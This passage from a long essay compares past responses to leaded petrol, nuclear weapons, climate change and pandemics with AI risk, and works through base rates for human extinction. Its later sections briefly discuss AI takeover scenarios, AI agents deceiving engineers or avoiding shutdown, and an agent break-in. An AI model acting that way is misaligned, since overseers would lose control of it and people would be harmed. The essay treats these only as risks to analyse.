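Leaded petrol began to disappear partly for a reason unrelated to lead's effects on health. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and carmakers met the new limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The new cars therefore needed unleaded fuel, and General Motors, which had helped to introduce the lead additive, now wanted it removed. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect public health, and the reductions went ahead after a long court case. The average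 level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

Poorer countries took longer. In the early 2000s 117 countries still used the fuel, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it in 2002, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Bribery was one obstacle. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the additive, pleaded guilty to paying officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

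UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. These figures match a 2011 estimate by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield for the worldwide phase-out, so they cover the gain from all countries, not just the last few to stop. Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each. They inferred exposure before the mid-1970s from fuel sales, because nobody had tested a national sample of Americans' blood for lead before then.

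The response to leaded petrol took far longer than the response to CFCs, even though by most of the six questions it should have been an easy problem. Midgley knew that alcohol also prevents knock, though General Motors could not patent it in the same way. Removing lead was cheap, and no country gained a strategic advantage by keeping it. The biggest difference was that university and government scientists led the research on ozone, whereas the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product and could say for decades that nobody had proved any harm. AI companies also do much of the research on the dangers of their own systems, although outsiders test some of those systems.

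### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of an element that would sustain one. He patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When German chemists split uranium in December 1938, he saw that a bomb might be possible and asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France not to publish results that could help Hitler.

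Most of the American group agreed, some reluctantly. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and reported in *Nature* in April 1939 that each split uranium nucleus releases more than enough neutrons to split others. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about the possibilities. American physicists began withholding their results in 1940, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in 1942.

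Szilard also helped start the race he feared. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Germany never came close, but the American project went on after Germany's defeat, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Two months earlier, Szilard and several colleagues had predicted in the Franck Report that using the bomb without warning would lead to an arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads.

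Binding limits on nuclear weapons came slowly. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles came in 1972. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. His forecast may have helped prevent what it predicted, because the same fear led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

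#### Success or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several incidents came close to causing a nuclear explosion or a war:

- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had kept one of them from exploding.
- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Its captain reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The accounts of people on board differ.
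- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because a real attack would have involved many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled the satellites.

A 2014 report by the British research institute Chatham House, *Too Close for Comfort*, listed 13 occasions since 1962 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons.

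An optimist can point out that something stopped the disaster every time, and that governments then improved their safeguards. After the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up an emergency hotline, and the United States fitted locks to more of its weapons. A pessimist can reply that the result depended too much on who happened to be on duty. Petrov thought his colleagues, whose training was purely military, would have reported an attack. Such a report would not necessarily have started a war, since his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to strike back.

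The absence of nuclear war can't settle the argument, because it is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of having no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945 would be 92%. At 1% a year it would be 44%, and at 3% it would be 8%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high annual risk but does little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, even before allowing for survivorship bias. That difference matters because the chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years would be 8% at 0.1% a year and 56% at 1%.

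#### Arms control in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026. But that total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year before. SIPRI expects new warheads to enter stockpiles faster than the United States and Russia dismantle retired ones, so the total may soon rise too. China had about 620 warheads and was expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026).

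New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted that there was no agreed limit between the two countries for the first time in decades. The two countries had reportedly made an informal promise to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked.

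On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. China refuses to negotiate cuts alongside the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger.

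Rivals have therefore managed to limit nuclear weapons, but only after each had built a great many, and the limits have not lasted. Of the four cases, this one gives the least reason to expect countries to agree in advance not to build something that could give them a decisive advantage, though it gives more hope that rivals can step back after a bad fright.

### Climate change

Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He lived in Sweden and welcomed the prospect of a warmer climate. In 1965, scientific advisers told President Lyndon Johnson that burning fossil fuels could change the climate in ways harmful to people. A panel for the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, which is close to today's best estimate.

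Oil companies also knew about global warming. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and his colleagues compared the warming projections Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63–83% of them accurate. In public, Exxon stressed the uncertainty. But unlike the lead industry, it did not control the research, and governments had good independent advice by the time they set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

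In 1992 governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Cass Sunstein cited estimates that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. In the same article, he put the American benefits of the ozone treaty at more than 170 times its costs. Later research generally puts the damage from climate change higher, but the contrast helps to explain why the United States supported the ozone treaty and not Kyoto.

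Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. UNEP estimates each year how much warming this approach would allow by 2100.

| UNEP report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), which attributes 0.1°C of the improvement between those years to changes in method. The latest figures come from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The outlook for pledges worsened in 2026 because the United States formally left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised past emissions upwards, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

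There has been some progress over a longer period. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP projected warming of 3–3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Other accounts start from about 4°C, perhaps because they leave out policies that governments had already adopted. Measured from UNEP's range, the projection has fallen by 0.2–0.7°C, about an eighth to a third of the way to the 1.5°C goal. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have also grown more slowly, by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015.

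But global greenhouse gas emissions have not clearly begun to fall. In 2025 they were about the same as in 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even on the lowest path that UNEP still considers possible, warming would reach 1.7–1.8°C before coming back down to 1.5°C, and emissions would have to fall by 45% by 2035. Countries' pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. In a study of 732 places in 43 countries, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and her colleagues attributed 37% of heat-related deaths between 1991 and 2018 to human-caused climate change.

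Forecasters have erred in both directions on climate change. Those who extended the trend in fossil fuel use were too pessimistic. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) notes that renewable energy has boomed since 2015 and that supplies of coal and oil have grown more slowly than expected. Subsidies in a few countries, followed by mass production in China, helped to cut the cost of electricity from large new solar plants by about 85% between 2010 and 2020. Schubert thinks people overlook this kind of response. Those who trusted governments' promises in 2015 were too optimistic, because UNEP now says that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, at least for a time. Forecasters may underestimate responses that need people to buy something cheaper and overestimate those that need people to give something up.

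### Pandemic preparedness

In the twenty years before COVID-19, governments received many warnings about pandemics and accepted most of them. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, they adopted binding International Health Regulations in 2005, which required every country to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Only about one country in five claimed to meet the requirements by the 2012 deadline. A 2011 review for the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe flu pandemic, and the 2014 Ebola epidemic exposed many of the same weaknesses.

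The last warnings before COVID-19 were close to what happened. Between January and August 2019, American officials practised their response to an imaginary flu virus from China that would kill 586,000 people in the United States. They found that nobody was sure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment quickly. That September, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The WHO estimates that it caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021, counting deaths from the disease and from its effects on health care.

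#### Rankings and results

In October 2019 a team including researchers at Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to handle an epidemic. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 930,000 more deaths than normal. New Zealand had slightly fewer than normal, because it closed its borders early and its measures against COVID-19 also stopped flu.

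Two later studies reached different conclusions about how badly the ranking failed. In 2022 a group writing in the *Lancet* compared 177 countries and found that scores on such indexes did not predict infections or deaths. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and his colleagues adjusted for each population's age and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index tended to have fewer excess deaths. The United States was still a clear exception.

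The adjustments are reasonable because, without them, poor countries with young populations and few death certificates can look safer than they are. The index probably measured something useful, but having laboratories and written plans did not guarantee that leaders would use them well. Britain had mainly planned for flu, and its official inquiry concluded in 2024 that it had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The importance of trust is a bad sign for the response to AI in the United States, where few people trust AI companies or the government to manage the risk.

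#### The vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines did far better than almost anyone expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine from the American company Moderna on 16 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence was published. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Oliver Watson and his colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. That figure is uncertain because it relies on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but the benefit was clearly enormous.

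Earlier research contributed to this speed. Scientists had worked for decades on mRNA, the material in both the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines, and research on related coronaviruses had shown them which protein to target. The US government also paid companies to build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. This is good evidence that a crisis can bring money and talent to a problem very quickly, but much weaker evidence about a danger for which researchers have no promising solution to speed up. Even this success came after millions of people had died or lost relatives.

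#### What governments have built and cut since

Governments made some lasting improvements in response to COVID-19. They set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022, strengthened the International Health Regulations, and adopted a WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. But the fund started with only about $2 billion, whereas a panel advising the G20 had called for an extra $15 billion a year in international spending. Governments also put off the hardest part of the agreement, which was how countries would share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines made from them.

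The United States, by contrast, has lost part of its ability to respond to pandemics within a few years of COVID-19 killing more than a million of its citizens. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though mRNA had produced the fastest vaccines of the pandemic. The country left the WHO in January 2026.

### The *Late lessons* studies

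The European Environment Agency (EEA) has collected many more cases of slow action. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covered 14 hazards, including asbestos. A British factory inspector had called asbestos dangerous in 1898, but Britain banned it only in 1999. The agency drew twelve lessons from the 14 cases, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. One was that regulators should be independent of the industries they regulate. The second volume (2013) added 20 case studies, including one on leaded petrol.

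The agency looked for cases in which societies acted too late, so together the two volumes can leave the impression that societies always do. The Nature Institute quotes the second volume's description of its cases as "instances where early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken". Such cases can show how responses go wrong, but not how often. Whether a response counts as a success also depends on what one expects. Protecting the ozone layer is the best-known success in environmental policy, yet the first volume includes it among late responses, in a chapter by Joe Farman, who helped to discover the ozone hole.

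Choosing only neglected warnings leaves out the ones that were wrong. The 2013 volume addressed this in Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They had searched the literature and asked experts for cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a harmless or trivial risk, and they found 88. After examining each one, they accepted only four as genuine:

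- the American programme of vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation to protect consumers
- the reaction to a fungus that attacked American maize in 1970

Hansen and Tickner's figure of four false alarms in 88 cases is correct, and it is a good answer to critics who cite long lists of needless scares. In many of the 88 cases, the risk was real. But the cases were drawn only from warnings that someone had already called false alarms, so the figure does not mean that only about 5% of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner also used a strict definition of a false alarm, which left out cases where scientists were still arguing about the risk or the warning had never led to regulation.

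The last condition matters most for forecasts of global disaster. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. A prediction like his can be badly wrong without counting as a false alarm in this study, because it did not lead a regulator to restrict anything. The two authors also had a position to defend, since they had concluded in an earlier paper on the same 88 cases that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

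The swine flu case shows that even rare false alarms can do harm. After a soldier died at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in about one in 100,000 of them. Officials had good reason to act on what they knew, but the episode damaged confidence in vaccination and made it harder to persuade the public to heed the next warning.

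### Why voters reward relief but not preparation

The European Environment Agency, in the closing chapter of its report, blames late action partly on short-term thinking in politics and finance. Voters contribute to this short-term thinking because they reward disaster relief but not preparation, as Healy and Malhotra found in the study mentioned in the previous section. They combined county results from the American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disasters and federal spending on them, to check whether the president's party did better in places that had received more money.

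Doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average, which can decide a close state. A president who moves money from relief to preparation therefore gives up votes, even if the change prevents far more damage.

Federal spending fits these incentives. Only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went on preparation, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021). But voters may not have noticed such a small amount, and they might reward a larger, more visible programme. The study also did not test how voters respond when the danger is new and many of them already fear it, as they do with AI.

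Americans who had been heavily exposed to natural disasters were no more willing to pay for preparation than people with little exposure, according to a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that Route Fifty describes. The researchers suggest that disasters mostly teach people about relief, because that is the help they see. Voters may therefore respond to an AI accident by asking for compensation and repairs, which is a problem for anyone who expects a warning shot to produce good AI policy. The study also suggests that opposition to preparation comes largely from not knowing how much more it achieves than relief, and governments can tell people that before the next disaster.

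## What base rates can be drawn from the past

Of the eight past risks in the previous two sections, people responded to four in time and to four late or only in part. This record suggests an even chance that humanity will respond adequately to AI if AI is grouped with these eight risks, but a different group could give a very different answer.

### One event, many reference classes

Suppose that 40% of new restaurants in a city close within three years. The figure is 70% on one street, but only 10% for restaurants that a certain owner has opened. If she opens one on that street, it belongs to all three classes, and each gives a different chance that it will close. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class usually resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples, and the narrowest contains only the new restaurant, which has no record yet.

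The problem is most obvious for people who define a probability as a frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main theories of probability also face it. One of them treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence, which is how most forecasters understand p(doom). Hájek thinks a probability always depends on a condition, such as being on that street. On this view, the three percentages don't contradict each other, but a bank still has to decide which one to use when the owner asks for a loan.

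Base rates are still a good place to start, because people who ignore them can make large mistakes. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team in Israel that was writing a school course on decision-making. The members, including an expert on such courses, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

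Forecasters distinguish the inside view, which works from the details of a project, from the outside view, which works from the results of similar projects. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in a 1993 essay, quoted in Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" if people apply both with equal skill. Philip Tetlock reports that the best superforecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case.

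Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thinks people use the term "outside view" too broadly. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, correcting for a bias by guesswork, and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The research that supports base rates does not support the other methods, so the shared name gives them undeserved credibility. He asked people to drop the term and say which method they are using.

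Kokotajlo also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on very few cases and looser similarities. Someone had told him that people must use the outside view to understand AI suddenly accelerating beyond human ability, because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since base rates are most useful when there are many past cases. By his standard, the eight historical cases are analogies to AI rather than a reference class.

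Another complaint is that arguments about base rates turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one that suits it better. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks the exchange can still be informative, because it shows which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. The eight cases can also show this.

### What the eight cases would give

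In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of success from a small number of trials: (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). It follows from assuming that, before the first trial, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If three trials have all failed, the rule gives 20% rather than zero, because three failures do not prove that success is impossible.

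Four successes in eight cases give (4 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 0.50, which can serve as r, the chance of an adequate response, in the earlier formula. The other invented values stay the same: a 50% chance that someone builds AI able to cause extinction and, if they do, a 2% risk of extinction with an adequate response and a 30% risk without one. The total risk is then 8.0%, but grouping the cases differently changes this result.

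| Cases included | Successes | r | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 8.0% |
| Those with an affordable fix | 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 5.0% |
| Those where rivals or producers gained by carrying on | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 12.2% |
| All eight, with nuclear weapons as a success | 5 of 8 | 0.60 | 6.6% |

The affordable fixes are the four successes and the removal of lead from petrol. The cases in which continuing was advantageous are leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and climate change. The last row is for readers who consider more than eighty years without nuclear war, and only nine nuclear powers, an adequate response.

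Even the grouping of these cases is open to dispute. Preparing for pandemics costs far less than suffering one, so it arguably belongs among the affordable fixes, which would lower r for that group to about 0.63. CFCs and recombinant DNA research could both be added to the group where rivals could gain by continuing. There is some reason to leave them out, because the ozone treaty restricted trade with outsiders and the research pause was short. But the trade restriction was part of the response, so leaving ozone out sorts the cases partly by how well people responded. With both included, the group has two successes in five cases, r is 0.43 and the total risk is 9.0%.

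Eight hand-picked cases prove nothing about AI. Even if they were a random sample, Laplace's assumption would give a 90% chance that the true success rate was between about 25% and 75%, which puts the total risk between 4.5% and 11.5%. The exercise only shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. The estimate more than doubles when the class changes from problems that were affordable to fix to problems where carrying on was profitable, even though this change adds no information about AI.

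AI seems most similar to the cases where those involved benefited from continuing, since companies and countries both expect to gain from it. That supports choosing an r below 0.50, but not 0.20 specifically, because that number depends as much on Laplace's starting assumption as on the three cases.

### Base rates for extinction

Freitas-Groff, an economist, looked for base rates of the outcome rather than of humanity's response. He collected dozens of figures in six broad classes to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong. Some are rates of extinction or serious failure, and others measure the share of available resources that a new and more powerful group has taken over. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period and the highest figure he found for extinction or failure.

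| Reference class | Average chance of extinction or serious failure | Highest figure | Average share of resources taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent or newly capable species | 6.7% | 67% | 6% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% | 14% (chance that a major invention transforms the world) |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 58.5% | no figure |
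| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.1% | 31% (share of the economy that AI could automate) |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.06% | no figure |
| Governments and companies | no figure | no figure | 20% |

Depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes, his starting estimates for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average was about 4% using the ordinary mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean, which very low figures pull down much further. He concluded that people can justify concern about AI without speculation, but that most of the classes do not support a greater than 50% chance of doom. He described the work as rough and warned readers not to treat it as definitive.

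The species class has the most influence on his result because he gave it the most weight. About half of all species of very large animals died out within a few tens of thousands of years of humans spreading across the world. He knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape. The figure is therefore about 50% if only humans count as an intelligent species, 6% if it is averaged over all great apes, and 0.1% if it is averaged over all 450 or so species of primate. The lowest figure seems the least relevant because it mostly reflects primates much less intelligent than humans, while people worry about AI that surpasses humans.

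He defends the comparison with animals by arguing that most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence in general. If any capable agent tends to gather resources and protect itself, intelligent animals should too, so their record is a test of the argument. One important difference is that people will design AI, whereas mammoths had no control over how humans evolved.

For inventions, he counted those that someone at the time could reasonably have feared would cause a catastrophe close to extinction. None has wiped out humanity, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. His version of Laplace's rule adds half a success instead of a whole one, which gives 1 / (2 + 2n) after n harmless inventions. Grouping the inventions into broad categories gave 5%, which corresponds to nine categories. Laplace's own rule would give 9%. Counting each invention separately gave 0.6%,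 although the history was the same. Nine harmless categories also cannot rule out a high risk. If each had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all.

The other classes are weaker guides. The figures for proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological attacks, are very low partly because it is hard to kill every human by accident. An AI that was trying to would be more dangerous. The figures for today's AI systems come from a database in which AI systems killed people in at most a few dozen incidents, and none of the statistical curves he tried fitted the data. A recalled car also has little in common with an AI that escapes human control.

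#### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff's fifty-year estimates for AI's control over resources that now belong to people were much higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These are mostly expected shares of resources, not probabilities of an AI takeover. AI could control a large part of the economy without harming anyone, for example by running factories as their owners wish. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between his figures for extinction and those for control. If he is right, surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together should produce higher estimates than surveys that ask about extinction alone.

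#### What the figures leave out

None of these figures estimates how well people will respond to AI, and the classes differ in how much response they already include. Giant sloths could not study the threat from humans or coordinate against it, so their extinction rate is closer to b, the risk without an adequate response. The record of inventions already includes the effects of safety measures, from laboratory rules to arms control treaties, so adjusting that figure for confidence in humanity's response would count the same response twice. Nobody can calculate r from an average of the two classes, because it mixes different quantities.

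### A slow technology or a stronger rival

The main dispute about reference classes for AI is whether it belongs with electricity or with conquerors. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk, take the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades. They do not mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

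"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes better AI methods from the products that use them, and both from the time people need to change how they work. That last step was slow with electricity, which barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained much from electric power only after their owners had rearranged the buildings around production lines, reorganised work and trained people differently.

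Their evidence for AI is similar. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Developers spent more than two decades improving self-driving cars because they could not safely let unreliable ones learn on busy roads. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators also have time to react. Automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and regulators responded with new limits that halt trading when prices fall too fast.

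If AI follows this pattern, the response to it will probably resemble the response to other industrial dangers, with many small failures and gradual improvements. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the median outcome but give no probabilities. A reader could accept their median and still think that extinction, a less likely outcome, has a 10% chance of happening.

On the opposing view, AI resembles a more capable group displacing a weaker one. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects examples, including the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, the British colonisation of Australia, and rats and snakes that wiped out island birds. The East India Company may be its most useful example for AI. The company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India, and local rulers gave it money, land and legal powers one bargain at a time. Companies and governments could hand control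 to AI systems in the same way, with no single moment when resistance seemed necessary.

The best reason to prefer these comparisons is that electricity has no goals, whereas a capable AI agent might deceive its engineers or try to avoid being shut down. Severin Field's survey found a similar division among AI experts, some of whom see AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

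The examples are one-sided, though. The essay matches each danger with precedents that caused serious harm, so it can't show how often a stronger group prevails. It leaves out the Norse settlers who abandoned North America around the year 1000 despite their iron weapons, and Ethiopia's defeat of an Italian army in 1896. The conquests also depended on more than superior ability. Hernán Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and Francisco Pizarro arrived in an empire that civil war and disease had weakened. Divisions within the weaker side helped the invaders, so cooperation between countries is an important part of any response to AI.

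#### What the evidence from 2026 adds

Recent evidence supports part of the normal-technology view. Todd found that AI's abilities have exceeded most forecasts while its economic effects have stayed small. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and adoption explains this combination well. Fast progress on ability tests does not refute them, because they never claimed that methods would improve slowly.

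However, they also argue that AI's risks come mainly from its use in society and not from its development, so the speed of progress in methods does not directly affect them. This is the weakest part of their case. The LEAP panel's experts gave a much higher risk of catastrophe for rapid progress than for slow progress. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in were also still in testing, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it. The break-in would still fit the normal-technology view if it was an ordinary security failure, as LeCun believes.

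How soon dangerous AI might arrive also affects which of the historical cases are useful precedents. The lead time before the first binding action was about five years or less for ozone, the year 2000 problem, recombinant DNA and pandemics, and 24 years or more for the other four. Even a slow response could arrive in time if dangerous AI is several decades away, but only the fast cases are encouraging if it is less than ten years away. Even quick rules can achieve little when countries do not carry them out, as happened with pandemics.

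Electricity is therefore a reasonable reference class for AI's effect on offices and hospitals, but not for the risk that a developer loses control of a powerful system. Conquest and invasive species are more like that risk, but the available examples are too selective a sample for estimating its probability.

### The cases people remember

Selection can distort a base rate even when everyone agrees on the reference class. People remember spectacular failures and a few celebrated successes but forget dangers that an engineer or inspector dealt with quietly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that societies handle 80 of 100 serious dangers in time. If historians write about half of the 20 failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will record ten failures and eight successes. A reader counting those cases would put the success rate at 44%, when the true rate is 80%.

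The error can also make humanity's response look better than it was. A society that has survived its worst mistakes may remember them as proof of its resilience, and people may count a warning as a success when the danger was never serious. Both errors are plausible, so a reader can't correct for them just by raising or lowering r.

A better method would be to choose the cases before knowing how they ended. Researchers could, for example, take every warning of a serious danger in a few leading journals from 1975 and follow each one to the present. They would have to judge how serious each danger was and whether the response was adequate, preferably without seeing each other's judgments. The base rate would still come from dangers less strange than superintelligence, but nobody could have picked the cases to support a conclusion.

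### Disasters that leave no witnesses

Human extinction is the extreme case of survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this bias leads people to underestimate the frequency of disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

In their example, each period of history has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Among periods that end with survivors, eruptions occur in 5 out of 55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who took that as the true rate would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

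In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because it leaves out the fact that survival is also evidence about the rate. Suppose people look back on eleven periods and find one eruption. If the true rate were 50% per period, humanity would have had only about a 0.1% chance of surviving that long. If it were 1 in 11, the chance would have been about 39%, roughly 280 times as high. Among survivors, a count of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely under the higher rate, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. Together, the two pieces of evidence still favour the lower rate by about 70 to 1.

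Thomas adds that a Martian studying Earth's history would reach the same estimate from the same facts, even though eruptions on Earth could never have prevented the Martian from existing. People could not have found evidence of their own extinction, but this does not weaken the evidence they do have.

Research on diet helps explain why people disagree about whether humanity's survival so far is evidence about extinction risk. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 learns nothing about their diet from their long lives, because she chose them for their age. If she had picked ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a great deal. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is informative, as in the second case. His argument relies on a disputed view about how people should reason from their own existence, as he acknowledges, but it is more convincing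 than the claim that people can learn nothing from survival.

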